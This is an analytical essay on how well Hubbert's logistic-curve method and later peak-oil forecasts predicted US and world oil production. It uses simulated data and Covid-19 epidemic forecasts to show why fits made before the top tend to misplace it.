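After Hubbert used these estimates to predict a date for the peak, they began to rise. Within five years other experts had published figures of 250, 300, 400 and 590 billion barrels, and Hubbert suspected that they were trying to escape his conclusion. So for his 1962 energy report to the National Academy of Sciences, he looked for a method that did not need anyone's estimate of U.S. oil.

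For each year, Hubbert added proved reserves to cumulative output to get the total oil discovered by then. Since 1925, cumulative output had followed cumulative discoveries with a lag of about ten and a half years. Cumulative discoveries had grown fastest around 1957, so he expected annual output to peak in 1967 or 1968. A logistic curve fitted to the discoveries gave the same date and an ultimate stock of 170 billion barrels.

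The lag was valuable because output alone showed no sign of the coming peak. In 1970, output in the lower 48 states was almost exactly on the straight upward line it had followed since 1932, so anyone extending that line would have forecast further growth.

In 1969 Hubbert moved his forecast of the peak to the first half of the 1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum. A table in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists his estimate of the total American oil stock that year as 168 billion barrels, while others estimated 400 billion to 1,000 billion. Companies had extracted half of 168 billion barrels by about 1968, and output was still climbing. A symmetrical curve peaks when half the stock has been extracted, so one based on his estimate cannot have produced the later date.

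### What happened

American oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's forecast was five years early using his own estimate of the stock and roughly on time using the larger estimate, the result his admirers usually quote. His 1962 method was two or three years early.

Hubbert did less well on the amount of oil. His curve for 200 billion barrels peaked at 3 billion barrels a year, and IEEE Spectrum notes that the actual peak was nearly 20% higher and that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what the curve showed. Part of the gap came from Alaska, whose northern fields lifted national output to a second, slightly lower peak of 9.1 mb/d in February 1986 (*World peak oil production still years away*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2011). But output in the older oil states also fell more slowly than Hubbert expected. *Hubbert math* (Claerbout and Muir, 2008) points out that output need not fall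 at the rate it rose, and that the rising side of the curve reveals little about the falling side.

Output reached a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which cracks dense rock with high-pressure fluid. Output passed the 1970 level in 2018. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives 13.7 mb/d for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 mb/d for 2026. The 2025 figure equals 5 billion barrels a year, over 40% more than in 1970. Cumulative output passed Hubbert's 200 billion barrels around 2010 and is now about 260 billion.

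The year 1970 still counts as a top despite the new record, but Hubbert's curves fall to zero without a second rise, so they are also a forecast for the years after 2008. That forecast was far too low. Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times the level on the 150-billion curve and more than six times that on the 200-billion curve.

### Skill and luck

Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, examined Hubbert's successful American forecast in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). He fitted logistic curves to the production figures that Hubbert had in 1962, assuming stocks of 150 billion to 600 billion barrels. All the curves fitted almost perfectly, with an r² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.9946 and 0.9991. The best fit assumed 150 billion barrels and put the peak in 1964. That was hard to believe in 1962, when American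 wells were producing 7.1 mb/d and could have produced another 3.6 mb/d. Past output could not determine the size of the stock, so Hubbert needed the geologists' estimates and the discovery figures.

Hubbert reviewed 14 published estimates, of which seven lay between 145 billion and 200 billion barrels and four between 300 billion and 600 billion. He sided with the lower group, and the discovery figures supported that choice. Companies had found about five large fields a year in the late 1940s but only about one a year in the 1950s.

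The American market also helped Hubbert's forecast. Demand for oil grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 3.9% a year in the 1960s, and when demand grows fast, the date of the peak depends less on how much oil there is. Cavallo calculates that even 350 billion barrels of easily accessible oil would have delayed the peak only to 1982. Prices were stable, partly because the Texas Railroad Commission and similar bodies in other states limited how much each company could pump. When American wells could no longer keep up with demand, cheap imports filled the gap, rising from 15.6% of demand in 1958 to 27% in 1972. Without them, oil prices would probably have risen, giving companies more reason to drill. Cavallo thinks output might then have peaked even before 1966, because American wells would have had to supply all of the growing demand. But higher prices could also have brought in new oil and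 delayed the peak. Hubbert's equation includes neither prices nor imports, so it could not have shown which effect would be larger.

Hubbert's largest piece of luck was that fracking came late. His estimate of all the oil Americans would ever extract was much too low, but most of the oil he missed reached the market after 2008. If companies had learned to frack shale cheaply in 1965, output could have kept rising through the 1970s, and the same estimate of U would have put the peak far too early. The date of a peak depends on how much oil companies can extract with the methods they have in the years around it.

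Some evidence suggests that the method can work without luck. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, simulated the world oil industry and applied Hubbert's method to its output. The method accurately estimated the total stock of oil as early as twenty years before the simulated peak, while estimates based on geological comparisons between regions were too high. This evidence is limited, however, because the researchers decided how technology and prices behaved in the simulation.

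### Was the theory flawed from the start?

Deming argues that a forecast from a single curve has no predictive value if another peak can always follow, and that Hubbert himself allowed for several peaks.

By 1955, companies in Illinois had extracted less than half of the 4 billion barrels that Hubbert thought the state would yield, so he concluded that a third wave of discovery and production was still to come. For the United States as a whole, he thought about two thirds of the oil was left, but he drew a single peak followed by a long decline. His rule that the area under the curve must equal the total recoverable oil allowed either shape in both places. Hubbert chose between them on geological judgement. His choice was reasonable, because the peaks of thousands of separate fields tend to average out over a whole country. But this averaging doesn't smooth out the effect of a technology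 that opens up a new kind of rock in several states at once.

Deming also cites the geologist Peter McCabe, who points out that Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. Output fell because customers stopped wanting the coal, and much of it is still in the ground. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that depletion caused the decline.

His attack on Hubbert's politics is weaker. In the 1930s Hubbert helped found the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers rather than markets to run the economy. His politics may explain why he left prices out of his model, but they don't affect whether the model works.

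Deming wants to restore the reputation of Hubbert's critics, who expected far more oil. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez called estimates of 150 billion to 200 billion barrels conservative and cited a government figure of 300 billion. At the current rate, cumulative American output will pass 300 billion barrels in the mid-2030s, so Gonzalez was much closer on the total. But with a total of 300 billion barrels, the logistic equation puts the peak between 1978 and 1984. Hubbert's estimates of the total were too low, but they gave a better forecast of the 1970 peak.

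Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil in the lower 48 states. They are partly right about geography. He did not count Alaska, which became a state in 1959, so the second peak of the 1980s does not count against his forecast. But leaving out Alaska does not excuse his missing the present boom. According to the agency's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), the lower 48 states produced 11.3 mb/d in 2025 even without the Gulf, more than the whole country did in 1970. Hubbert's forecast also included 20 billion barrels of offshore oil, although defenders sometimes suggest that it covered only oil on land.

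The argument about technology is better. Hubbert stated in 1956 that his reserve figures covered oil that companies could extract "by methods now in use", which excludes fracked oil. He separately listed 1,000 billion barrels of American oil shale, but that is a different resource, a rock that yields oil only when heated. Deming treats 200 billion barrels as the most that Hubbert thought possible, but in 1956 Hubbert used that figure only to test what would happen if his main estimate was too low. By 1967, though, he was insisting that the country would never produce more than 200 billion barrels in total, whatever methods it used.

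*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) offers the best numerical defence of Hubbert's theory. Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant, used data up to the spring of 2018 and separated fracked oil from the rest of American output. Without fracked oil, output closely followed a single logistic curve for about a century, with a midpoint in June 1976. On this account, Hubbert's theory looks sound, and fracking looks like the start of a second curve.

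But Modis also used this second curve to make a forecast, which has already failed. He put its midpoint in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, and expected total American output to fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025. Actual output that year was 5 billion. Splitting the oil into two kinds makes the first curve fit well in hindsight, but nobody knew in 1956 that there would be a second curve, and in 2018 the method could not predict when it would peak.

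### The world forecasts

In the 1956 paper Hubbert also forecast world output, using a stock of 1,250 billion barrels. He started with Weeks's survey estimate of about 1,000 billion and raised the Middle East figure from 155 billion to 375 billion after large discoveries there, calling the new figure a rough order of magnitude. He assumed output would peak at two and a half times its 1956 level, or 12.5 billion barrels a year, which put the peak at about 2000. The date depended on this guess about the peak's height as well as on the stock.

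Both numbers were far too low. According to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, world output passed 12.5 billion barrels a year in 1966, and cumulative output passed 1,250 billion in 2011. Those figures include natural gas liquids, which Hubbert left out, but removing them would shift the dates by only a few years. His two errors partly cancelled. With the 7% annual growth he had observed and a stock of 1,250 billion barrels, the logistic equation would have put the peak in the early 1990s, earlier than his forecast of 2000. The peak has not yet come, so the timing error is at least +26 years.

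In 1969 Hubbert gave two new estimates of the world stock, 1,350 billion and 2,100 billion barrels, with peaks in about 1990 and 2000. Under the higher estimate, output would have reached 37.5 billion barrels in 2000, or 103 mb/d, which is more than the world was producing even in 2025. The oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979 slowed the growth of consumption, so companies did not extract half of the 2,100 billion barrels until about the end of 2004. Slower growth explains about five years of the error. The other two decades or more arose because the stock estimate was too low, output did not follow a symmetrical curve, or both.

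The problem persisted with more data. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fits the model to world output up to 2016. The straight-line plot gives an ultimate stock of 1,740 billion barrels, while fitting the S-shaped curve directly gives 1,922 billion and a peak in 2001. By the end of 2016, the world had already extracted 1,423 billion barrels, and companies and governments reported another 1,707 billion in proved reserves, for a total of 3,130 billion. Some of those reserves may not exist, but even without a third of them, the total would be about 2,560 billion. Output had also been rising for fifteen years since the supposed peak. Yet the fitted curve typically differed from actual cumulative output by only about 20 billion barrels, less than one year's production.

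## What data from before a top can reveal about its date

The logistic fits to American and world oil output showed that a curve can match past output very closely and still give a badly wrong date for the top. The same problem affects every quantity that grows along an S-shaped curve, including the number of people who have caught a disease. Forecasters need the date of the top while growth is still fast, when the data contain the least information about it.

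### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

In the logistic equation, yearly output as a share of cumulative output equals k(1 − Q/U), where Q is cumulative output, U is the total recoverable stock and k is a constant. When a region has extracted 5% of its oil, that share is 95% of k. If the stock were twice as large, the region would have extracted only 2.5% of it, and the share would be 97.5% of k. To tell the two stocks apart, a forecaster has to detect a difference of less than 3% in a figure that wars and recessions change by much more, while also estimating k from the same data.

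*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that when population growth is observed only in the early and middle parts of the curve, the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide, although perfect data would still determine the ceiling. The growth rate and starting size are much easier to estimate from early observations.

An invented oil region illustrates the effect on dates. Its ultimate stock is 100 billion barrels, k is 7%, and output peaks in 2000. Records begin in 1935, when companies have extracted about 1% of the stock. Each year's output differs from the curve by a random amount, typically 10%, and the forecaster knows cumulative output exactly. For each possible stock, the forecaster finds the growth rate that best fits the data and keeps the resulting curve unless it can be rejected at the 95% level. The table lists the curves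 kept when the random errors happen to cancel out.

| Share extracted when the data end | Last year of data | Stocks that fit (billion barrels) | Dates of the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1980 | 70 to 187 | 1993 to 2012 |
| 35% | 1991 | 84 to 124 | 1996 to 2005 |
| 50% | 2000 | 91 to 111 | 1997 to 2003 |

Twenty years before the top, the possible dates span 19 years. Even in the year of the top, they span about six years, so the forecaster can't tell whether output has peaked. With data that stop at 10%, in 1969, the earliest date that fits is 1986 and there is no latest date, because the data also fit exponential growth that never ends.

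Forecasting is also easier under these conditions than in practice, because the invented region's output really does follow a logistic curve and each year's error is independent of the last. In a real region, a recession or a war can depress output for years. If each error lasted five years, the 46 years of data up to 1980 would carry about as much information as nine independent years, and even at 20% the forecaster could not rule out endless growth.

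Real quantities need not follow a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Two curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one begins to slow, so even an infinite number of perfect observations from before then could not show which ceiling is right. At 7% growth, a ceiling ten times as high puts the top 33 years later. Fitting a logistic curve to those observations would produce a definite answer, but its precision would come from the choice of equation.

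Sandberg and colleagues also simulated outbreaks in a population split into two groups, with 10% and 90% of the people, that had different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Two outbreaks with quite different settings followed the same path for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases came mostly from one group. Similarly, American oil output before 2008 contained no information about how much oil fracking would later release.

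### Why fits tend to end growth too soon

Wide ranges alone do not explain why forecasts are usually early. In the invented region, random errors are as likely to exaggerate the slowdown as to hide it, so about half the forecasts would be early and half late. The late ones would also miss by more. With data up to 1980, the range runs from 7 years before the true date to 12 years after it.

Modis, the consultant who analyzed fracked oil separately from the rest of American output, had by his own count fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote that whatever program a forecaster uses, the fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the constraints of the procedure allow. Larger errors in the data make this bias worse because they allow lower ceilings to fit. His remedy is to fit the data several times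 with different weights and keep the result with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent years the most weight.

The remedy depends on judgement and sometimes corrects too little. Modis used it to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later his forecast was 18% too low. He replied to critics, fairly, that this error lay within the expected margin, but it was also in the direction he had tried to correct.

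Sandberg and colleagues tested the bias on artificial data. They estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last at about 27% of the true ceiling of 1. The average estimate over 500 repetitions was 0.88. The method initially treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average estimate would have been correct without any data, and the data pulled it down. When the researchers supplied the true growth rate, the average rose to 1.04, but individual estimates became more scattered. The size of the bias in this test depends partly on the upper limit of 2, which a real forecaster would have no reason to impose.

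In another of their simulations, an artificial epidemic, the fitted date of fastest growth moved later with each new forecast until the real turning point arrived. Anyone who fitted the curve repeatedly would have kept announcing that the peak was close. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to settle at about twice the current level. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so these estimates place the peak at the present. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound.

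A logistic forecast will also be early if growth slows sharply for some reason other than depletion and then continues at the lower rate, because the equation attributes any slowdown to depletion. For example, a logistic fit treats the whole slowdown in oil consumption after the price shocks of the 1970s as depletion, which makes the estimated stock smaller and the predicted peak earlier.

The opposite error is also possible. In the family of curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling, yearly output rises without slowing until its peak, then immediately starts to fall. Because the data show no slowdown before the peak, any logistic fit made before then would put the peak much too late. The direction of the error therefore depends on how growth ends as well as on the fitting program. Modis's rule applies to logistic curves fitted to ordinary noisy data and need not hold for every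 quantity.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and the mathematician Alain Debecker measured how far a fit can be trusted at each stage of growth. They fitted some 35,000 curves to artificial logistic data with random errors added. They compiled the results into tables giving the uncertainty of each parameter for a given share of the curve observed, error on each data point and confidence level. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted the same margin with 95% confidence.

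For an oil region at its midpoint, with k at 7%, a 20% error in the ceiling moves the estimated top by five to seven years. By the time a forecaster has data for half the curve, the region has already reached its top.

Modis applied the tables to energy data up to 2018:

| Curve | Share observed | Uncertainty of ceiling | Uncertainty of midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fracked oil | 30% | ±30% | ±1.5 years | 95% |
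| World energy use | 70% | ±14% | ±3 years | 90% |
| Other American oil | 85% | ±2.8% | ±3 months | 95% |

The midpoint marks the top for the two oil curves, but the curve for world energy describes yearly rather than cumulative use, so its midpoint, in 1997, marks the fastest growth. The date for fracked oil looks precise for so early a stage because that curve rises very fast, with a k of roughly 30% a year. For a k of 7%, the same relative uncertainty would be about ±6 years, which agrees with the example of the invented region.

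The forecast for fracked oil still missed by more than its margin of error, since American output was setting records in 2025. The tables give the error that remains when growth is logistic and the ceiling doesn't change. They don't account for companies finding ways to extract more from the same rock, or for prices that make more drilling worthwhile, so a margin of error taken from them is a minimum.

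Forecasters disagree about how early a fit becomes useful. In a review of forecasting methods by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, Modis cites the view that forecasters should not trust any estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, also questioned fits from the first half of an epidemic. But Sandberg and colleagues credit them with a more hopeful rule, that prediction becomes reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. A forecaster needs the ceiling to apply this rule, and if the estimate is too low, the quantity will seem to have passed a third of the true ceiling before it has. Sandberg and colleagues point out that Tátrai and Várallyay greatly underestimated the final number of cases.

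### Epidemics as a test

The Covid-19 pandemic of 2020 was a quick and public test of these methods, because an epidemic peaks within weeks and many countries had one at the same time. By comparison, an oil forecaster may wait decades to learn whether a predicted date was right.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They used a model in which people who can catch the disease move in and out of confinement, while infected people recover or die. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 14 March. The researchers fitted the model to official figures up to 29 March, using a Bayesian method, which gives a probability to every combination of parameters instead of picking the best one.

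The fit followed past cases well, but it gave only a 26% chance that active cases would peak under the measures then in force. In the other 74% of outcomes, the lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it. The 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and active cases peaked around 18 April.

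The formula for the peak shows why the model could not give a firm date. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, m the rate at which they recover or die, q the rate at which people enter confinement and p the rate at which they leave it. The number of days from the start of confinement to the peak is

t = ln[βq / (m(p + q) − βp)] / (p + q)

The peak exists only if m(p + q) is larger than βp. When the two are nearly equal, a tiny change in either one moves the date by weeks or removes the peak. With Castro and colleagues' median values for the other rates, the peak comes after 62 days if 0.2% of confined people leave confinement each day, after 87 days if 0.3% do, and never if 0.4% do. Nobody could measure compliance precisely enough in March 2020 to distinguish between these cases.

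Castro and colleagues tested whether better data would have helped by generating an artificial epidemic from the model itself, with no errors or gaps. Growth in this epidemic slows from a doubling every 1.7 days to one every month, but it never stops. A fit to these perfect data still left a wide range of possible paths, including a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. The fit therefore correctly indicated that a peak was very unlikely, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about how fast cases would grow. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

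Even after the peak, the forecast went wrong within about two weeks. In a fit to data up to 9 May, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

The Spanish result doesn't explain why forecasts of tops are usually early. The fit favoured no peak at all, so weak information about the turning point doesn't always produce a date that is too soon. The choice of model matters more. A logistic curve must level off, so fitting one always produces a top, while Castro and colleagues' model also allowed growth to continue. The April peak didn't refute the 26% figure, because the government tightened the lockdown after the data ended. The forecast was for the earlier measures, and nobody can know whether those would have been enough.

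*Data-driven modeling reveals a universal dynamic underlying the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marsland and Mehta, 2020) tests how forecasts improve as a peak approaches. Marsland and Mehta fitted a symmetrical S-curve, the cumulative form of the normal distribution, to Italian deaths, using only data available 15, 13, 10 and 5 days before deaths peaked. Fifteen days before the peak, the fit gave almost no information about its date or the final number of deaths. Ten days before, the range for the final number was still more than 15,000 deaths wide. It shrank to a small fraction of the total only a few days before the peak.

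The warning came only a few days ahead, but the whole wave was short. In almost every region studied, the standard deviation of the fitted bell curve was between 8 and 11 days. On such a curve, Italy had recorded about 15% of the wave's eventual deaths ten days before the peak and about 30% five days before it. An oil region with a k of 7% reaches 30% of its final total 12 years before its top. The Italian test therefore agrees fairly well with the synthetic examples when both are measured by the share of the curve observed. The data become useful to a forecaster only after roughly a third of the final total has accumulated.

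Marsland and Mehta's forecast for Massachusetts shows how wrong a fit can be when it places the peak too early. With data up to 15 April, they estimated that daily deaths had peaked on 14 April and that total deaths would reach 1,993, with a range of 1,302 to 5,366. The fit put the peak one day before the data ended and the final total at about twice the deaths so far, the pattern Sandberg and colleagues describe. Daily deaths peaked in late April, and the state had recorded about 8,000 deaths by the end of June.

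The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, had fitted the same type of curve but added assumptions about social distancing and how long an outbreak lasts, based on Wuhan's experience. It forecast a peak on 5 May and more than 8,200 deaths, which was close on the total and somewhat late on the date. But outside assumptions did not always help. In mid-April the institute projected about 60,000 deaths for the whole United States by early August, and the country passed that number before the end of April.

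Logistic fits to case numbers improved in the same way as the fits to deaths. Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted infection counts from China and Italy using the first 7, 14 and 30 days of data. In China, only the fits that included data from after the peak matched the observed curve in a statistical test. In Lombardy, even the fit to 30 days predicted the following days poorly. Their explanations include lockdown breaches, changes in testing and late reporting.

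Some epidemic forecasts made months later were no better. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that S-curve forecasts had consistently underestimated the pandemic, but they had no complete collection of forecasts, and bad failures are easier to remember than modest successes.

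Epidemic and oil forecasts share the same mathematical difficulty, but the comparison is limited because different events disrupt their curves and push the peak date in different directions. Governments and frightened citizens change the course of an outbreak within days, partly in response to the forecasts, and a new wave can follow when they relax. Oil output responds more slowly to prices and new technology.

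### What outside information is worth

If past output can't determine the ceiling, a forecaster needs another source of information about it. In the invented oil region, the possible dates for the peak covered 19 years given data up to 1980, when companies had extracted 20% of the stock. Knowing the growth rate k exactly would shrink that range to 11 years, while knowing the ultimate stock exactly would shrink it to about one year, which is narrower than a forecaster without that knowledge could manage even in 2000.

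In an epidemic, the size of the population limits how many people can catch the disease for the first time. The number of people each patient infects at the start, R, gives a tighter estimate. If people mix evenly, new infections begin to decline once a share of 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is two thirds when R is 3. But early in an outbreak of a new disease, R is uncertain, and people change their behaviour long before that many are immune.

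Oil has no equally obvious upper limit. A forecaster can do as Hubbert did and estimate the total amount of oil that companies will eventually extract separately, rather than infer it from the production curve. An error in that estimate shifts the forecast date of the peak, however well the curve fits past production.

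## Estimates of the remaining stock that keep growing: world oil forecasts since 1989

Past output gives little information about the ultimate stock, U, so most forecasters of the world oil peak since 1989 have tried to estimate U directly. Their estimates have kept rising, and each rise has moved the forecast date later.

### Adding up the stock

An estimate of U has four parts. The first and most certain is past output, which was about 1,150 billion barrels by the end of 2008. The second is the reserves in known fields. Engineers estimate how much oil a field's rock contains and multiply it by a recovery factor, the share that wells can bring to the surface, which averages about 35% worldwide. The third is reserve growth, meaning later increases in the estimates for those fields, and the fourth is the oil in undiscovered fields.

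Geologists estimate undiscovered oil by extrapolating from past discoveries. Companies usually find the biggest fields early. *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), the main report of a review by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), estimates that there are about 70,000 oil fields and that up to 500 of them account for two thirds of all the oil discovered. A graph of total discoveries against the number of exploratory wells therefore rises steeply and then flattens, and geologists can extend it to estimate what more drilling would find. The method works well in a thoroughly explored region with one kind of geology, but it can't predict a new kind of field.

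Bentley, Miller and colleagues (2009) compared fourteen forecasting models in *UKERC Review of Evidence for Global Oil Depletion*. The IEA put U at 3,577 billion barrels, while Leif Magne Meling of the Norwegian company StatoilHydro probably used 3,149 billion. Their figures for oil already extracted or in reserve were almost the same, at about 2,370 billion and 2,320 billion. But the IEA expected 402 billion barrels of reserve growth and 805 billion of new discoveries, while Meling expected 520 billion and 309 billion.

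The lowest total, 1,840 billion barrels, came from LBST, a German consultancy. By the end of 2025 the world had extracted about 1,730 billion, or 94% of that total, and output was at a record high.

### Why the estimates rise

Part of the rise comes from cautious reporting. American securities rules long allowed companies to count oil as proved only if production or a conclusive test had confirmed it, so companies added a large field to their reserves piece by piece as they drilled it. *Global Oil and Gas Depletion*, Bentley's open letter to energy modellers, reproduces the resulting figures. American proved reserves were 38 billion barrels in 1960, enough for 12 years. Over the next 44 years companies extracted more than 100 billion barrels, yet they still reported reserves of 29 billion at the end.

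Careful forecasters avoided this problem by using the oil industry's "proved plus probable" figures, which are meant to give the most likely size of each field. Roger Bentley, a former research fellow at the University of Reading, argued in his letter that most reserve growth comes from reporting and shrinks when forecasters use these better data. It does shrink, but his own figures still show large British fields growing by an average of 50% in one industry database and smaller ones by 25%. Sorrell and colleagues, including Bentley, later concluded that cautious reporting was not the main cause of reserve growth.

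In 2000 the US Geological Survey predicted that the reserves of known oil fields outside the United States would grow by about 610 billion barrels between 1995 and 2025. Critics objected that it had based this figure on American fields, where strict reporting rules exaggerate growth. But Bentley and colleagues report that after 27% of the period, the fields had achieved 28% of the predicted growth. The critics therefore seemed to be wrong about growth, although much of it came from countries with unreliable figures. They were right to doubt the Survey's forecast of new discoveries, which had reached only 11% of the amount it thought remained to be found.

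Some increases in reserves were probably not new oil. Between 1984 and 1989, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela raised their declared reserves by a total of about 300 billion barrels without matching discoveries. All six belonged to OPEC, the exporters' cartel, which was basing production quotas partly on reserves. Many geologists reasonably subtracted some of this oil from their estimates, but their predicted dates for the peak then depended on how much they chose to subtract.

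Better recovery increases the amount of oil that can actually be extracted. The IEA estimated in 2008 that raising the average recovery factor from 35% to 50% would add 1,200 billion barrels, more than the world had extracted by then. Higher prices have a similar effect, because they make more of the known oil profitable to extract. Bentley and colleagues point out that improved recovery often comes late in a field's life, when output is already low. It can therefore add a lot to U but delay the peak less than a forecaster would expect from the extra barrels.

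Forecasters have also had to add new kinds of oil to their estimates. The largest surprise was tight oil, which companies extract from dense rock by fracking. When the American boom was well under way, Common Dreams (2013) quoted a UKERC study's conclusion that tight oil was unlikely to change the outlook much, partly because the resource seemed "relatively modest".

### How a growing stock moves the date

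Suppose a forecaster expects production to peak when the world has extracted half of U, the estimated total of recoverable oil. If Q is cumulative output and P is constant yearly output, the peak is (U/2 − Q)/P years away. If the estimate of U rises by *u* barrels a year, the halfway mark rises by *u*/2 a year, so the forecast date moves later by *u*/(2P) years every year.

By the end of 2005, on Deffeyes's figures, the world had produced 1,007 billion barrels of oil (Q) and was producing 26.3 billion a year (P). A forecaster who put the ultimate total (U) at 2,200 billion would have expected the peak at the halfway mark of 1,100 billion. The remaining 93 billion barrels would have taken about three and a half years to produce, so the forecast would have been mid-2009. Reserve growth outside the United States had been running at about 21 billion barrels a year. If the forecaster had left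 this growth out of U and then had to add it each year, the date would have slipped by about five months a year, and the world would have reached the halfway mark in late 2011.

If U had risen by 40 billion barrels a year, the forecast date of the peak would have moved nine months later each year, and the world would have produced half of U in 2020. If U had risen by 53 billion barrels a year, twice annual output, the peak would always have been three and a half years away. In both cases, a forecaster could have used the best available estimate and still predicted the peak too early, because the method assumes that the estimate of U will not change.

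Jean Laherrère, a French geologist formerly at the oil company Total, has raised his estimates faster than that. In 2003 he put the stock of all oil liquids at 3,000 billion barrels. *How much oil remains for the world to produce* (Laherrère, Hall and Bentley, 2022) put it at 5,000 billion, a rise of about 105 billion a year. With output at about 33 billion barrels a year, the formula implies that the forecast date should have slipped by about 30 years. It slipped by 20 to 30 years, from 2010–20 to around 2040.

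The forecast date of the peak can also slip when the estimated stock stays the same. Richard Miller, a geologist at BP, built an unofficial model that added up future output field by field. Boyle and Bentley (2008), in *Global oil depletion*, report that he had to keep postponing his forecast peak even though his estimate of undiscovered oil needed no major change. Companies were developing new fields later than he had assumed, so output was always lower than he had forecast, which left more oil for later.

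### The record since 1989

Colin Campbell, a British petroleum geologist, did more than anyone to revive Hubbert's idea for the world as a whole. In 1989 he wrote that world output was reaching its peak. He and Laherrère then used the database of Petroconsultants, a Geneva firm, to estimate U for each country. They assumed that a country's output would grow until the country had extracted half its oil, and would then decline as the country extracted a fixed share of what was left each year. Their 1998 article in Scientific American, "The End of Cheap Oil", brought the idea to a wide audience.

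Other forecasters reasoned differently. L. F. Ivanhoe, an American geologist, assumed that world production would follow the same curve as earlier discoveries. Samsam Bakhtiari of the National Iranian Oil Company doubted that Saudi and Russian reserves were as large as declared. Pierre-René Bauquis, a former manager at Total, assumed a larger stock than most forecasters did. Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker to the oil industry, read technical papers on Saudi fields and concluded that their output would soon fall.

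Most of the forecasts in the table come from lists compiled by Bentley and his co-authors. The dates for Simmons and for Laherrère's 2003 forecast come from a 2005 report that Robert Hirsch and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Energy. The last two columns give the timing error for conventional crude and for total output. In 2018 the IEA dated the highest output of conventional crude to 2008, two years later than its 2010 estimate. Total output set its latest yearly record in 2025, so the errors in the last column are minimums.

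| Forecaster | Made | Top forecast | U (billion barrels) | Liquids covered | Error if conventional crude topped in 2008 | Minimum error for all oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 1989 | 1989 | about 1,600 | Conventional | +19 | +36 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1995 | 2005 | 1,800 | Conventional, without natural gas liquids | +3 | +20 |
| Ivanhoe | 1996 | 2010 | 2,000 | Conventional | −2 | +15 |
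| IEA | 1998 | 2014 | 2,300 | Conventional | −6 | +11 |
| Simmons | 2003 | 2007–09 | not given | All oil | n/a | +16 to +18 |
| Laherrère | 2003 | 2010–20 | 3,000 | All liquids | n/a | +5 to +15 |
| Bauquis | 2003 | 2020 | 3,000 | All liquids | n/a | +5 |
| Bakhtiari | 2004 | 2006–07 | not given | Probably conventional | +1 to +2 | +18 to +19 |
| Deffeyes | 2005 | 2005 | 2,013 | All crude | n/a | +20 |
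| Campbell | 2008 | 2008 | 2,425 | All oil | n/a | +17 |
| Laherrère and colleagues | 2022 | about 2040 | 5,000 | All liquids | n/a | −15 |

Every forecast for all oil whose date has passed was early, by at least 5 to 36 years. If conventional crude peaked in 2008, the forecasts for it made from 1995 onwards have a good record, since they missed by no more than six years and two of them were late. The record for all oil is poor either way, and Simmons, Deffeyes and Campbell in 2008 all forecast the peak of all oil or all crude.

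The fourteen models in the 2009 comparison are a fairer sample than a list of famous names, because Bentley and colleagues set out to cover the prominent forecasts of the previous five years and included those that predicted no peak. Nine of the models predicted that limits on extraction would cause a peak before 2030. Eight of those nine gave dates between 2006 and 2020, and seven of the eight covered almost all kinds of oil, so they have been early by at least 5 to 19 years. The ninth, Meling's, gave 2028 and can't be judged yet. Some of the forecast production levels were further off than the dates. For 2030, Campbell expected output of 57 mb/d and LBST expected 39 mb/d, which would now require a fall of about 60% in five years.

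A forecast by specialists who met in 2006 has held up much better than most of those in the table. Hart Energy reported that 75 geologists, engineers and geophysicists from 18 countries expected output to reach a plateau between 2020 and 2030, at 10% to 20% above its 2006 level, and to stay there for 20 to 30 years. Output in 2025 was about 22% higher than in 2006, so their forecast was slightly low, and it is too early to judge whether they were right about the plateau.

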